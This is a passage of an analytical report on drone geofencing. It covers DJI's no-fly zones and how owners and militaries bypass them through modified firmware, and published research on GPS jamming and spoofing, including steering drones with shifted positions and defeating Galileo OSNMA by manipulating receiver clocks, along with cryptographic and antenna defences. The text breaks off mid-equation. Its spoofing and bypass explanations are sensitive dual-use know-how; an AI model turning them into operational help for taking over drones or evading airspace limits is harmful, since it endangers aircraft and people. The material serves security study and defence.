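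A drone that checks signatures can still have other faults that let its owner take control. In *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues (2023) took apart DJI's firmware, examined the hardware and looked for errors by sending the drones large numbers of malformed messages, a technique called fuzzing. On two models and their remote control, they gained the highest level of access to the software, which could let a user disable its protective functions. They also found faults that an attacker might trigger remotely to crash a drone in flight.

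Ruhr University Bochum (2023), where most of the team worked, reported 16 vulnerabilities and said the researchers had told DJI about all of them before publishing. Its press release first said DJI had taken steps towards fixing them, but the university corrected this on 3 March 2023 because DJI had already fixed them.

Fixes like these work only if the drone's owner installs them. Owners want the fix for most security faults because the attacker is someone else, but the person trying to get round a geofence may be the owner, who then has good reason to refuse it.

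DJI has since claimed that its newer equipment resists tampering. In May 2026 DJI (2026) published the results of a five-month test of the Air 3S and the Matrice 4E by OnDefend, an American security company. The testers bought the consumer drones in shops without warning DJI. According to DJI, the remote controls withstood every attempt to modify their firmware, and the testers found only ten faults, all low-risk. DJI authorised the test, which covered only two of its models.

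Strong firmware may not be enough to enforce a no-fly zone. IT之家's *盗版 DJI RedFly App 网上叫卖* reported in October 2026 that a Chinese newspaper's reporters had tested a drone in a no-fly zone in Fuzhou. The drone would not take off with DJI's own software, but it took off and flew normally with an altered copy of the flight app and satellite positioning turned off. The geofence depended on a genuine app and a known position. It allowed flight when the drone had no position, and DJI may have had little choice about this, because people also fly drones indoors, where satellite signals seldom reach. DJI responded by telling customers not to download such apps and warning them of crashes and legal penalties.

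As a last resort, users can replace the flight controller, which also removes the fence. The frame and motors will work with another controller, including one that runs an open-source autopilot and lets the operator decide whether to have a fence. Signature checks can't prevent this, because the computer that performs them has been removed. DJI had assumed that the fence would stay with the aircraft, and it had no technical way to stop users from replacing the controller. Few owners needed to go so far, because they could buy a drone without a fence from another maker.

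### Modified firmware in the war in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both use DJI drones in combat, although DJI opposes this and has stopped selling to either country. Their forces buy the drones through third parties and have them reprogrammed, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. Soldiers face other problems besides the no-fly zones, including DroneID, a signal in which DJI drones broadcast their own position and the pilot's. Schiller and colleagues showed that DJI did not encrypt it and that a receiver built from cheap parts could read it.

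In July 2023 a group of Russian volunteers began making software for troops at the front. A few weeks later they released "1001", modified firmware for the Mavic 3, a DJI quadcopter that both armies use widely. According to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, the firmware removed the no-fly zones, the limits on height and distance, and the DroneID broadcast. It also let the drone fly without GPS, so that false satellite signals could not mislead it. Nobody could restore the original firmware afterwards.

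The group did not publish its firmware. Soldiers or suppliers took their drones to service centres, where staff installed it from laptops the group provided and kept updated from its servers. Shakirov thinks this was meant to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainians, though there have been occasional reports of leaks. By August 2024 the network had more than 400 centres in Russia and near the front.

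Its makers announced 100,000 modified drones on 16 August 2024, 200,000 on 2 March 2025 and 250,000 at the end of May 2025. Sam Bendett, an analyst of the Russian armed forces, doubts the figures and considers them impossible to verify. Shakirov finds them plausible because they amount to roughly 500 drones a day, or one or two for each centre. Even if the figures are accurate, they count every drone ever modified, many of which must have been lost in the fighting.

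Defeating the geofence took expert work only once, and after that each new drone needed little more than a visit to a service centre. DJI could hope that most hobbyists would not bother, because modifying even one drone takes time and skill, but an army has workshops, money and a strong reason to try.

The Russian operators had escaped DJI's control, but they now depended on a volunteer group whose servers an enemy could reach. In July 2025 unknown attackers broke into those servers, put a false message on the laptops' screens and shut the system down. The group checked its recent firmware and reported that nobody had altered it, but told the centres to disconnect their laptops. Shakirov estimated that each day of the pause would leave between 500 and 560 drones unmodified, though other modified firmware was available. He guessed that Ukrainian military intelligence was responsible, since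 it had claimed an attack on a similar Russian project in February 2024.

### What the zones prevented

DJI built the geofence for ordinary owners, and an army's success in removing it is little evidence of how it affected them. That effect is hard to measure because radio detectors record flights, which a working geofence prevents. A refused take-off can be detected only if someone nearby is monitoring radio signals when the pilot switches the drone on.

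A writer in Commercial UAV News recalls that his team, which protected restricted airspace, picked up the signals of DJI drones "dozens and dozens of times" as their pilots kept switching them off and on, apparently puzzled that the motors would not start. The delay gave police time to find the pilot and explain the rules before the drone left the ground. The usual alternatives, such as jamming, carry risks for other aircraft and radio users. These are one person's recollections from sites with a team on watch, and he gives no count of the drones that did fly. They fit DJI's account of the fence as a device for owners who did not know the rules.

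His recollections also qualify his claim that the zones never prevented anything. A pilot who knew the system could get past it, but one who didn't lost several minutes, which was useful at a guarded site. At an unguarded airport, the same pilot might have found the unlocking page and flown, or given up.

DJI draws the opposite conclusion from its European experience. It removed the enforced zones there in stages from January 2024, and a year later reported "no evidence of increased risk", without giving any figures. Airports and police would notice only some of any extra flights, so this is weak evidence that nothing changed. Researchers could use the staged removal for a better test, comparing drone sightings near airports in countries that lost the blocks in January 2024 with sightings in countries that kept them until the following January, and comparing DJI's drones with other brands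 in the same places. If the blocks had mattered, flights by DJI drones in forbidden areas should have risen first where the company removed the blocks first.

### The end of enforced zones

In January 2024, DJI turned its no-fly zones into enhanced warning zones in a first group of countries that included the United Kingdom, Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and DJI announced that the rest of the European Union would follow in January 2025. DJI made the same change in the United States on 13 January 2025. Heliguy's *DJI Removes Majority Of Its Drone Geofencing Restrictions* describes the effect at Gatwick, near London, where five types of DJI zone had surrounded the airport. After the update, only an enhanced warning zone remained, which a pilot could pass by confirming a message.

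DJI justified this by saying that regulators hold the pilot responsible for each flight and had not made geofencing compulsory in more than ten years. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirmed to Hunterbrook that it does not require manufacturers to install it. American drones now have to broadcast a Remote ID, a kind of electronic licence plate, which DJI said gave the authorities the means to enforce the rules themselves.

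The company also complained about its own system. The zones based on Annex 14 did not match the FAA's maps. According to DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025), a pilot could within moments get the FAA's approval to fly near an airport, through an automated service, but then wait hours or days for DJI to unlock the drone. In Poland, according to benchmark.pl's *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA*, drones outside any official restricted zone could fail to take off because DJI's map marked the spot as closed.

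Wrong maps and slow unlocking are reasons to improve a geofence. DJI could have loaded the official maps, accepted the FAA's approvals automatically and still blocked everyone else from taking off. It did switch to the FAA's maps, in the same update that removed the blocks. Only the argument about the pilot's responsibility supports removing the blocks, and it amounts to a view that a manufacturer should not enforce the law on its customers.

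Some online commentators read the change as retaliation for a bill, passed by the US House of Representatives in September 2024, that would in effect have banned new DJI drones. DJI denied this and said that it had planned to make the change months earlier. The withdrawal had started in Europe eight months before the House vote, which supports DJI's account.

Others objected on safety grounds. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reported criticism from Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy. The Commercial UAV News columnist expected more flights in restricted airspace. Remote ID can help police find a pilot, but it does not prevent a flight. The columnist also rejected DJI's claim that Remote ID made enforcement easy, since owners of older drones were unlikely to comply and some of the technology had limits.

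On 9 January 2025, four days before the American change, a DJI Mini hit a Canadian firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles and damaged its wing. The FAA had closed the airspace to other traffic. Engadget reported that the drone may not have been transmitting a Remote ID, so the FBI had to look for the pilot by other means. American rules exempt recreational drones under 250 grams from Remote ID. The pilot later received 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and had to pay $156,000.

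DJI still enforced its zones in the United States on the day of the collision, so the accident counts against the old system, though critics cited it as a warning about drones without geofencing. Hunterbrook quotes the trade site DroneXL's explanation that a drone could enforce a new temporary zone only if it had been online before the flight to receive the data. If this drone had not, its map did not include the zone around the fire. The pilot was also legally required to check the airspace, but he still flew there.

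### Where DJI still enforces its zones

On 17 November 2025, exactly ten years after launching GEO, DJI (2025) extended the change to "all remaining international markets". It applied first to consumer and professional drones, then to agricultural drones through firmware updates from December. DJI planned to close its unlocking service in early 2026 because those markets would have no locked zones left. Taken literally, the announcement also ended the blocks in Iraq and Syria, although DJI did not name either country. In the European Union, DJI drones with an official class mark have used only national maps since January 2026, in line with EU rules that require drones to warn their pilots about restricted areas.

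China, DJI's home market, is the main exception. The phrase "international markets" excludes it, and the drone that was blocked from taking off in Fuzhou shows that DJI was still enforcing zones there in October 2026. Chinese regulations back up the zones by letting police fine someone who flies an illegally modified drone in controlled airspace up to 500 yuan. In serious cases, police can confiscate the drone and fine the operator 1,000 to 10,000 yuan.

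Some drones elsewhere presumably still enforce the old zones, because pilots had to connect the app to the internet and accept the update that removed them. Without the update, a drone would still not take off near airports marked on a map that DJI no longer uses.

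## False and missing satellite signals

The owners who bypassed DJI's zones had physical access to their drones, but a geofence can also be defeated by radio, because it relies on a position that the drone calculates from satellite signals. Jamming stops the drone from calculating its position, and spoofing makes it calculate a false one. Both work on a drone with its original firmware, and both can also ground a drone that is allowed to fly.

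### Why a small transmitter is enough

Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel. GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres up, so a transmitter one kilometre from a drone is about 20,000 times closer. If both radiated equally in all directions, the transmitter would need only about one 400-millionth of the satellite's power to match its signal strength at the drone. Satellites aim their signals at the Earth, which narrows the gap, but a small battery-powered device can still easily produce a stronger signal at the drone.

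Jamming needs little more than power, since the noise only has to hide the satellites' codes from the receiver. Spoofing is harder because the attacker has to produce a consistent set of false signals, one for each imitated satellite, that together lead to a chosen position and time. This takes engineering skill but no secret information, since the codes and message formats of civil GPS are public, though military GPS signals use a secret code. Like any radio receiver, a GPS receiver follows the strongest signal it finds. *SemperFi* (Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues, 2021) explains that a receiver following false signals ignores the genuine ones and works out its position, speed and time from the attacker's.

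Spoofing has become much cheaper. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide knew enough to build a sophisticated spoofer from scratch with a year of dedicated effort. By 2021, Sathaye and colleagues put the cost of spoofing hardware below $100, because software-controlled radios had become common and programs that generate the signals were public.

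Drone makers have no obvious substitute for satellite navigation. A drone also carries motion sensors, a compass, an altimeter and often cameras, but according to Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*, only the satellite receiver works in all weather and stays precise throughout a flight.

### Abrupt and gradual takeovers

In a gradual takeover, the attacker transmits copies of the satellite signals that line up with the genuine ones at the drone's antenna, then makes the copies slightly stronger. The receiver moves over to the copies without a break, and the attacker slowly shifts the position they produce. To line up the signals, the attacker must know the antenna's position to within a few metres, which is difficult when the drone is moving.

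An abrupt takeover skips the step of matching the false signals to the genuine ones. The false signals act as noise at first, and the receiver loses the genuine satellites. It then searches from the beginning and finds the false ones, usually after tens of seconds. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) calls this "hard" spoofing and the gradual kind "soft", and notes that earlier researchers expected the interruption to give the attack away. But drones often lose their signals between tall buildings, so manufacturers program them to wait and carry on when a signal returns, without considering that it might come from an attacker.

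A geofence can fail in the same way. Suppose a lock prevents a weapon from arming when the receiver reports no position, then works normally once it reports one. In an abrupt takeover, the lock would block arming during the interruption but use the false position half a minute later. A gradual takeover causes no interruption, so the false position goes unnoticed unless another sensor's readings conflict with the receiver's.

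### What each attack does to each fence

The effect of false or missing satellite signals depends on the kind of fence, the drone's true position and, under jamming, whether the fence fails open or closed.

| What the drone receives | Keep-out fence, such as an airport zone | Keep-in fence, such as an approved target area |
|---|---|---|
| A false position in a permitted place | The drone takes off or flies inside the forbidden zone | The drone leaves the area without a response, and a weapon limited to the area can arm outside it |
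| A false position in a forbidden place | A drone flying legally stops, lands or refuses to take off | A drone inside the area turns back or lands, and a weapon there stays disarmed |
| No position, and the fence fails open | The zone has no effect | The drone or weapon can act outside the area |
| No position, and the fence fails closed | The drone stays on the ground everywhere, or lands if it is flying | The weapon cannot arm, even inside the area |
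| A false time | A temporary closure appears to be over, or an old one appears to be in force | An expired approval appears valid, or a valid one appears to have expired |

A false position moves the fence. If x is the drone's true position and the attacker adds a shift e, the drone computes

x̂ = x + e

The fence permits flight while x̂ lies in the approved area A, so the drone can actually fly anywhere in A moved by −e. In the earlier example of a field 400 metres wide, a false shift of 150 metres to the east lets the drone fly 150 metres beyond the western edge and keeps it out of the easternmost 150 metres. For a circular target area with a radius of 5 kilometres, the shift must exceed 10 kilometres before the enforced circle lies completely outside the approved one. Proving the inside-or-outside calculation correct does not prevent this, because the error is in the position it receives.

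A fence centred on the take-off point stays in the right place if spoofing shifts the drone's measured position by the same amount throughout the flight, including when the drone records its home position. The errors in the two positions then cancel. If the spoofing starts or stops during the flight, they no longer cancel, and the drone applies the fence in the wrong place.

The equation also shows how an attacker steers a hovering drone. The drone keeps its computed position at a fixed point h, so x + e = h and x = h − e. If the attacker's shift e grows eastwards at 2 metres per second, the drone flies west at the same speed. Its computed position stays at h, so a keep-in fence around h isn't triggered, however far the drone travels.

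An attacker can therefore manipulate some of a drone's responses to a fence breach. An attacker can push a drone that holds its position, and one that returns home will stop at a point displaced by −e from its real home. Landing and cutting the power need no position, but an attacker could still trigger either at a chosen moment by making the drone compute a breach.

### Capturing a drone

In December 2011 Iran displayed a CIA surveillance drone with only light damage. An Iranian engineer said that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it head home on autopilot, and had then used false GPS coordinates to make it land in Iran. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims highly questionable because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. They report that some experts conjecture Iran could have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civil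 ones, if the drone had been programmed to fall back on civil GPS. No evidence has confirmed this, but encrypted signals give little protection to any drone that switches to civil GPS when they are jammed.

The US Department of Homeland Security then invited Shepard and colleagues, from the University of Texas, to test the idea on a civilian drone, which they did on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Their target was an unmodified Hornet Mini, a helicopter about 1.5 metres long and weighing about 4.5 kilograms, typical of those police forces used. It combined its satellite receiver with an altimeter, a magnetometer and motion sensors. The drone hovered about 18 metres above a sandy basin while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away.

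The team used a gradual takeover. The spoofer captured the receiver at once and created a false movement, and the autopilot flew the other way to correct it. In the last three captures the operator forced the drone down. The Hornet Mini took its height from the altimeter, not the satellites, but it used the receiver's vertical speed to predict its height, so a false speed was enough to make it descend. *Drones in Distress* (Eldosouky, Ferdowsi and Saad, 2019) later assumed in its model that spoofing cannot affect a drone's altitude. The Texas result shows that this depends on the drone's design, so spoofing could also defeat a fence's floor or ceiling.

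The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* describes the team's test as the first known unequivocal demonstration of its kind. The team briefly controlled one hovering drone, with a safety pilot ready to intervene. Shepard and colleagues stress that making a drone crash with a spoofer is easy, but controlling it precisely is hard because the spoofer's operator has to know the drone's true position to within metres from moment to moment and predict how the autopilot will react.

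*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) worked out the theory of capture and control in more detail. Its method makes a drone accelerate by giving it a false velocity in the opposite direction. Noh and colleagues pointed out that the simulated drone's direction of motion kept changing, which would be dangerous near buildings, and that the model left out the backup modes consumer drones switch to when the satellite signal looks wrong.

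Eldosouky and colleagues modelled an attacker who wants to avoid setting off such checks. An attacker willing to risk detection can impose any position, but a covert one can only impose positions within some distance E of the drone's real position, which limits how far it can turn the drone. If the drone is a distance D from its destination, the largest change of heading is the angle whose sine is E/D. With E at 50 metres, that is about 3 degrees when the drone is a kilometre from its destination and 30 degrees at 100 metres. Eldosouky and colleagues tested their framework only in simulation. If a drone's other sensors can cap the false shift at 50 metres, a fence designer can add 50 metres to the fence's buffer and treat spoofing like any other position error.

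### Spoofing a no-fly zone

Lin Huang and Qing Yang, researchers at the Chinese internet security company Qihoo 360, used false GPS signals to attack keep-out fences. eWeek's *Chinese Unicorn Team Hacks GPS at DefCon* (2015) describes two videos that Huang showed at the DefCon security conference in August 2015. In one, the team flew a drone inside a DJI no-fly zone in Beijing after false signals had placed it in Las Vegas, outside any such zone. In the other, a drone flying where DJI allowed it to came down after false signals placed it inside a no-fly zone.

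According to eWeek, this drone "literally dropped out of the sky", while Noh and colleagues write that the attack forced it to land. A landing would fit DJI's description of how its drones reacted when they detected that they were inside a zone. GPS World's *Inexpensive hack spoofs GPS in smartphones, drones* identifies the drone as a Phantom 3 and reports that the researchers wanted manufacturers to fix the weakness in the satellite receiver chip. That fix would not have helped drones already sold.

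The videos show that both attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed. The second attack works only because the drone has a geofence, which gives an attacker an extra way to stop it. An attacker has to steer a drone with no fence to bring it down, as the Texas team did, but a drone with a keep-out fence will land itself if it computes a position inside the prohibited area.

### Four consumer drones

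Noh and colleagues proposed spoofing as a defence against intruding drones. Jamming a drone may make it hover or land, leaving any explosives on board in the place the defender wants to protect. Their method, which they call "safe-hijacking", leads the drone away instead. With government approval, they first sent the abrupt kind of false signal to four drone models flying a preset route, to see how each reacted.

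| Drone | When it lost the satellite signal | When a signal returned, genuine or false |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Held its height by barometer | Hovered, using the new signal |
| DJI Phantom 4 | Hovered with the help of its optical sensors | Hovered, using the new signal |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Hovered | Resumed its route |
| 3DR Solo | Held its height by barometer | Continued without satellites until the pilot changed the mode |

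The Phantom 4 also received GLONASS, the Russian satellite system, so the researchers had to block GLONASS as well as send false GPS signals to capture the drone. The 3DR Solo was the best protected against an abrupt takeover because the false signal did not affect it once it had stopped using satellites.

The team then tried ten times to steer each of the two Phantoms and the Bebop outdoors, and measured their direction from video shot by another drone overhead. All the drones flew roughly in the intended direction. The Phantom 3 was up to about 19 degrees off course, though eight of its ten runs were within 10 degrees. The Phantom 4 was less than 3 degrees off, probably because of its extra sensors, and the Bebop at most 10. An error of 19 degrees would put a drone about 160 metres to one side after half a kilometre, so the operator would have to keep correcting its course. Ten successes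 in ten attempts would also be unsurprising if the method failed one time in five.

Capturing a 3DR Solo requires a gradual takeover, because the drone stops using satellites after an interruption. The researchers tried this only in a simulator, from 15 false starting positions, and the errors stayed under 9 degrees. There they could insert the false position directly into the software, without having to match real radio signals at a moving antenna. The result shows that the drone's checks on its own position were insufficient, but how hard the attack would be in the field is still unknown.

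The Solo's behaviour suggests that, as a precaution, a weapon that loses its position should stay disarmed for the rest of the flight. This would stop abrupt spoofing from arming it in the wrong place, but an enemy could then disarm it for good by jamming it briefly.

Noh and colleagues dismiss the risk to other aircraft because airports stop take-offs and landings when they detect a drone. But airliners already in the air nearby still use satellite navigation, so a defender would have to keep the false signals very local.

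### The drone that refused

An abrupt attack failed against a newer DJI drone in 2022. In *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022), Kumar, Kasbekar and Maity first reviewed seven successful attacks on drones by other groups. In all seven the drone was hovering, standing still or in a laboratory, so these attacks provide little evidence about drones in forward flight, which are the most likely to cross a boundary.

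Their own tests, near Madurai in southern India, used signals that imitated positions in and around Mumbai, nearly 1,200 kilometres away. They targeted four Android phones and a DJI Mavic 2 Pro. Two of the phones could use two satellite systems and the others three. One phone rejected every false signal. Even outdoors, with the genuine satellites in view, the other three accepted a stationary false position, and two of them also followed a false moving track. Takeovers took longer outdoors, more than 90 seconds for a moving track.

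The phone on the Mavic's controller accepted the false signals both indoors and outdoors, so the map in DJI's app showed the controller in Mumbai. The drone did not accept them and, in the outdoor test, recorded its true position as its home. Kumar and colleagues concluded that DJI had closed the weakness found in its earlier drones, but they did not know how.

There are other possible explanations. The Mavic also received GLONASS, and the Phantom 4 had resisted false GPS signals for as long as it could receive GLONASS. The false position was also too far away for any drone to have flown there in the time available, so a simple plausibility check would have rejected it. Shepard and colleagues would have started the false position at the drone's real position and moved it away slowly. Kumar and colleagues left attacks with better-matched signals to future research.

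When software uses the pilot's position as well as the drone's, it matters whether an attack targets the drone or its controller. Noh and colleagues describe a 2016 demonstration by Luo with a Phantom 3 Advanced set to follow its owner's phone. Luo falsified the phone's position, and the drone moved accordingly, although its own receiver was working properly. A geofence that takes any of its data from a phone or ground station is exposed to the same attack.

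### Swarms, ground stations and pilots

Drones in a swarm share their positions by radio, and each one steers by what its neighbours report. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, used a simulator to test whether spoofing one drone could make another crash. Each drone's control software balances reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying in formation. In one example with five drones, the last drone is passing an obstacle on the right when spoofing makes its neighbour drift further to the right. The gap between them grows, the pull back into formation outweighs the push away from the obstacle, and the last drone flies into it.

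False shifts of only 5 or 10 metres were enough in this example. Yao and colleagues write that most defences ignore shifts of up to 10 metres because ordinary satellite navigation can be wrong by as much. They built software that searches for such attacks and tested it on two widely used swarm algorithms. The first version succeeded in 48.8 per cent of cases on average with one algorithm and in none with the other. An improved version reached 60.2 per cent with one and 86.5 per cent with the other. These figures measure how often the search found a harmful attack in simulation, not how likely a real attack would be to work. Yao and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the swarm's route, its control algorithm and the obstacle's position.

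A geofence would not prevent this collision, because the drones can collide without leaving their approved area. It could still help if keeping formation drew a drone towards the boundary. The attacker spoofed only a neighbouring drone, so the drone's own fence would have the right position and respond normally. A swarm that used a single fence, based on the position of a leading drone, would lose this protection.

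Enforcing the fence from the ground does not necessarily solve the problem. The station that Azeem and colleagues use to jam drones at a boundary gets a drone's position over Wi-Fi from the drone's own satellite receiver. False signals near the drone would therefore mislead the station as well, and a hostile drone would not send its position. Azeem and colleagues list resistance to spoofing as future work. A ground station that tracked drones by radar would not have this weakness.

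A human supervisor may not notice spoofing either. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) put 30 student pilots through three spoofing scenarios in a simulated small-aircraft cockpit. In one, false navigation data steered them towards the wrong airport. Before flying, the students rated their confidence in GPS at 4.78 out of 6 on average. The most experienced group was more confident than the others, though not significantly so at the 5 per cent level. Professional pilots in a comparable earlier study had averaged 5.59.

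The students could discover the diversion by comparing the two screens, because the simulator could not falsify the moving map. A drone operator may lack this check, because the map on the operator's screen usually shows the position the drone itself reports. Video may reveal the error, but only over terrain the operator recognises, and not in cloud or darkness.

### Diverted drones and disturbed traffic

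Outside experiments, it is easier to confirm that interference happened than to explain it. Yao and colleagues cite a drone show in Hong Kong at which 46 drones crashed because of GPS jamming. Sathaye and colleagues cite reports that false signals affected thousands of ships in Shanghai. Durieux and colleagues describe a recent surge of spoofing attacks on aircraft and base their wrong-airport scenario on a real case. Counts of affected ships and aircraft probably miss many gradual takeovers, because crews report what they notice, and a receiver that raises an alarm when it loses its signal may not do so when it follows a good imitation.

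Many more claims come from the war in Ukraine, where Ukrainian officials have said that false signals turn Russia's long-range attack drones away from their targets. During 2024 and 2025 Ukraine's air force also reported drones that had disappeared from its radar, separately from those it had shot down, and often attributed the losses to electronic warfare. These counts do not show how many drones were diverted, because jamming, a technical fault or an empty fuel tank can also make a drone disappear, and Russia launches cheap decoys along with its armed drones.

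Confirming a diversion would take better evidence, ideally the memory of a recovered drone compared with a radar track of the same flight. If the drone had recorded itself on its planned route while radar showed it many kilometres away, false signals would be the likely cause. If it had recorded no position, that would point to jamming. Without such data, it is hard to tell why a drone came down in a neighbouring country. The government that launched it has a reason to blame interference, and the country where it landed has a reason to suspect intent.

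Russia's DJI drones run modified firmware that lets them fly without GPS, which is indirect evidence that false signals cause problems for its forces. A pilot can steer a small drone by its camera without satellite signals, but a long-range drone that flies to stored coordinates has no pilot to correct its course.

Such a drone is still dangerous after it is diverted. Suppose it flies to a stored target while false signals shift its computed position 3 kilometres to the east. It will dive at a point 3 kilometres west of the target, which in a city may be another residential district. Restricting the warhead to arm only inside an approved area around the target would not prevent the explosion, because the drone's computed position would be exactly on the target. Jamming would be safer for the people below if the lock kept the warhead unarmed when satellite signals were lost, although the drone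 would still fall somewhere.

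## Making the position hard to fake

A drone can resist false satellite signals by checking that the signals it receives are genuine, or by working out its position from something an enemy cannot imitate by radio, such as its own motion or the ground below. The equipment has to fit a vehicle that may weigh a few kilograms and fly only once. For a geofence, the equipment must be accurate in normal conditions and also limit how wrong the position can be while someone is trying to falsify it.

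### Signed navigation data

The cheapest check is Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which Galileo has broadcast since July 2025. It lets a receiver verify that the orbit and clock data came from Galileo and that nobody has changed them.

OSNMA attaches a short code, called a tag, to the data. Galileo computes the tag from the data and a secret key, and a receiver with the same key can repeat the calculation and compare the results. Anyone who has the key can also forge tags, so a public service can't give it out in advance. Galileo instead reveals each key after receivers have stopped accepting tags made with it. The satellites send the data in one 30-second frame, the tag in the next and the key in the one after that.

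A receiver also has to tell a genuine key from an invented one. Galileo's operators therefore generate the keys as a chain, starting from a random last key and working backwards with a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform and practically impossible to reverse:

Kᵢ = Hash(Kᵢ₊₁)

The satellites release the keys in the opposite order. A receiver that gets Kᵢ hashes it repeatedly until it reaches the first key, K₀, which Galileo has signed with an ordinary digital signature. Someone who has Kᵢ can check every earlier key but cannot compute the next one.

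All this works only if the receiver has the right time from another source. Without a correct clock, it could not tell that a message was out of date, so an attacker could wait for a key, forge data with it and transmit the result. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) require the clock error to be less than half of a set tolerance. The tolerance is typically 30 seconds, which means the clock must be right to within 15 seconds. With an error of up to 165 seconds, a receiver can still use a second type of tag, whose key arrives five minutes later. Beyond that, it must not use OSNMA.

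This takes almost no effort for a drone that someone switches on and sets before each flight. An ordinary quartz clock that gains or loses 20 millionths of a second every second takes more than eight days to drift by 15 seconds. The clock in a munition that has spent six months in a crate could be off by five minutes, so the crew would have to set it before launch, over a connection that nobody can interfere with. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) points out that an adversary can delay the messages that a receiver exchanges with a time server.

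*Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on four receivers that support OSNMA, two of them commercial products. The researchers tampered with the receivers' clocks and then sent false signals that agreed with the wrong time. All the attacks passed the check and gave the receivers positions that the researchers had chosen. The attacks did not have to break the cryptography, because the attacker controlled both of the times that the receivers compared.

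Even with a perfect clock, OSNMA leaves a larger gap, because it checks only what each signal contains, while the receiver calculates its position from when each signal arrives. The European guidelines state that a position computed from authenticated data still "cannot be considered authenticated". Suppose an enemy picks up genuine signals at one place and retransmits them to a drone at another. Each signal's travel time then reflects the distance from its satellite to the enemy's antenna, plus an extra delay that is the same for every signal. The receiver's equations treat a delay common to all satellites as an error in the receiver's own clock, b, so the receiver removes it and computes the position of the enemy's antenna.

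Engineers at the receiver manufacturer Hexagon tested a prototype in a Norwegian field trial in September 2023. Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy report in *OSNMA* that it raised an alert whenever the organisers had invented navigation data or altered the OSNMA fields. When the organisers rebroadcast genuine signals, the prototype reported the data as authentic even though the computed position was false.

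The same engineers found that the check was available 99.87 per cent of the time over 24 hours on a Calgary rooftop with a clear view of the sky, but less than 79 per cent of the time in a van among the city's downtown towers. A drone at a few hundred metres usually has a clear view of the sky, so jamming is a greater concern than buildings. OSNMA is transmitted on one frequency band, and a receiver that loses that band cannot perform the check.

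Price is no obstacle to using OSNMA. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that one manufacturer has built it into a chip for watches and tracking tags. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the European Union has needed a tachograph that can use OSNMA. A tachograph records drivers' hours, so its user, like the user of a geofenced drone, may have a reason to falsify the position.

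### Authenticating the ranging signal

A stronger check authenticates the ranging code. Military GPS has this protection because an enemy without its secret code cannot generate a convincing signal. A weapon that uses it can still be jammed or deceived by retransmitted signals. Receivers without the code cannot use the service.

It is also poorly suited to expendable drones. Someone has to distribute current keys and load them into each receiver, and an enemy who recovers an unexploded drone also gets whatever is stored on it. Governments therefore restrict these receivers and require tamper-resistant hardware. An armed force can accept these constraints more easily for a cruise missile than for thousands of cheap drones assembled in workshops.

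Civil GPS has nothing equivalent yet. In an April status briefing, the U.S. Space Force (2026) listed the oldest civil signal, which carries no authentication, as the fully operational one. A proposed remedy is Chimera (Chips Message Robust Authentication), which replaces small pieces of the public ranging code with secret markers. In *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package*, Cole and Shah (2026) describe how a receiver stores the incoming signal, obtains the key shortly afterwards, calculates where the markers should have been and compares them with its recording. A forger who transmits before the key is public has to guess the markers.

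In Chimera's slow version, the satellites broadcast the information from which the receiver derives the key, and the receiver can check the signal every three minutes. The fast version allows a check every 1.5 or 6 seconds, but its keys come over the internet or another network. A drone in a jammed area may have no such link, and depending on one gives the enemy another connection to cut.

So far Chimera is an experiment on one satellite, NTS-3, and one satellite is too few to provide a position. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) designed NTS-3, and The Cipher Brief's *Inside NTS-3* reported its arrival in orbit in August 2025. Cole and Shah write that a future GPS service might use an adapted version of Chimera.

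Galileo's second service is closer to completion. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* explains that the satellites will encrypt the ranging code of one signal. Users will download files containing extracts of the secret code, each encrypted with a key that OSNMA will broadcast later. During flight, the receiver records the signal, waits for the key, decrypts the extract and checks whether it appears in the recording. This suits a cheap drone better than military GPS does, because the crew can load the files before launch and the drone holds no long-term secrets that an enemy could capture. Tests with the first encrypted satellites began in December 2025, and the programme planned to encrypt nearly the whole constellation during 2026.

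An enemy can still pick up the genuine signal, including its secret parts, and retransmit it at once. Such a relay can only delay the signal, so a receiver with an accurate enough clock would detect the delay. To limit the position error to a few hundred metres, the clock must stay accurate to within about a millionth of a second. Miniature atomic clocks can do this for about an hour, but they cost thousands of dollars, which may be more than the price of the drone.

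### Antenna arrays

Cryptography can reveal a false signal, but a drone needs several antennas to recover a genuine one drowned out by noise. A signal from one side reaches each antenna at a slightly different moment, so a processor can delay and weight what each antenna receives, then add the results so that signals from a chosen direction cancel out.

The number of directions follows from simple algebra. With N elements, the processor chooses N weights, w₁ to w_N. Cancelling one source of interference imposes one equation,

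w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_N a_N = 0

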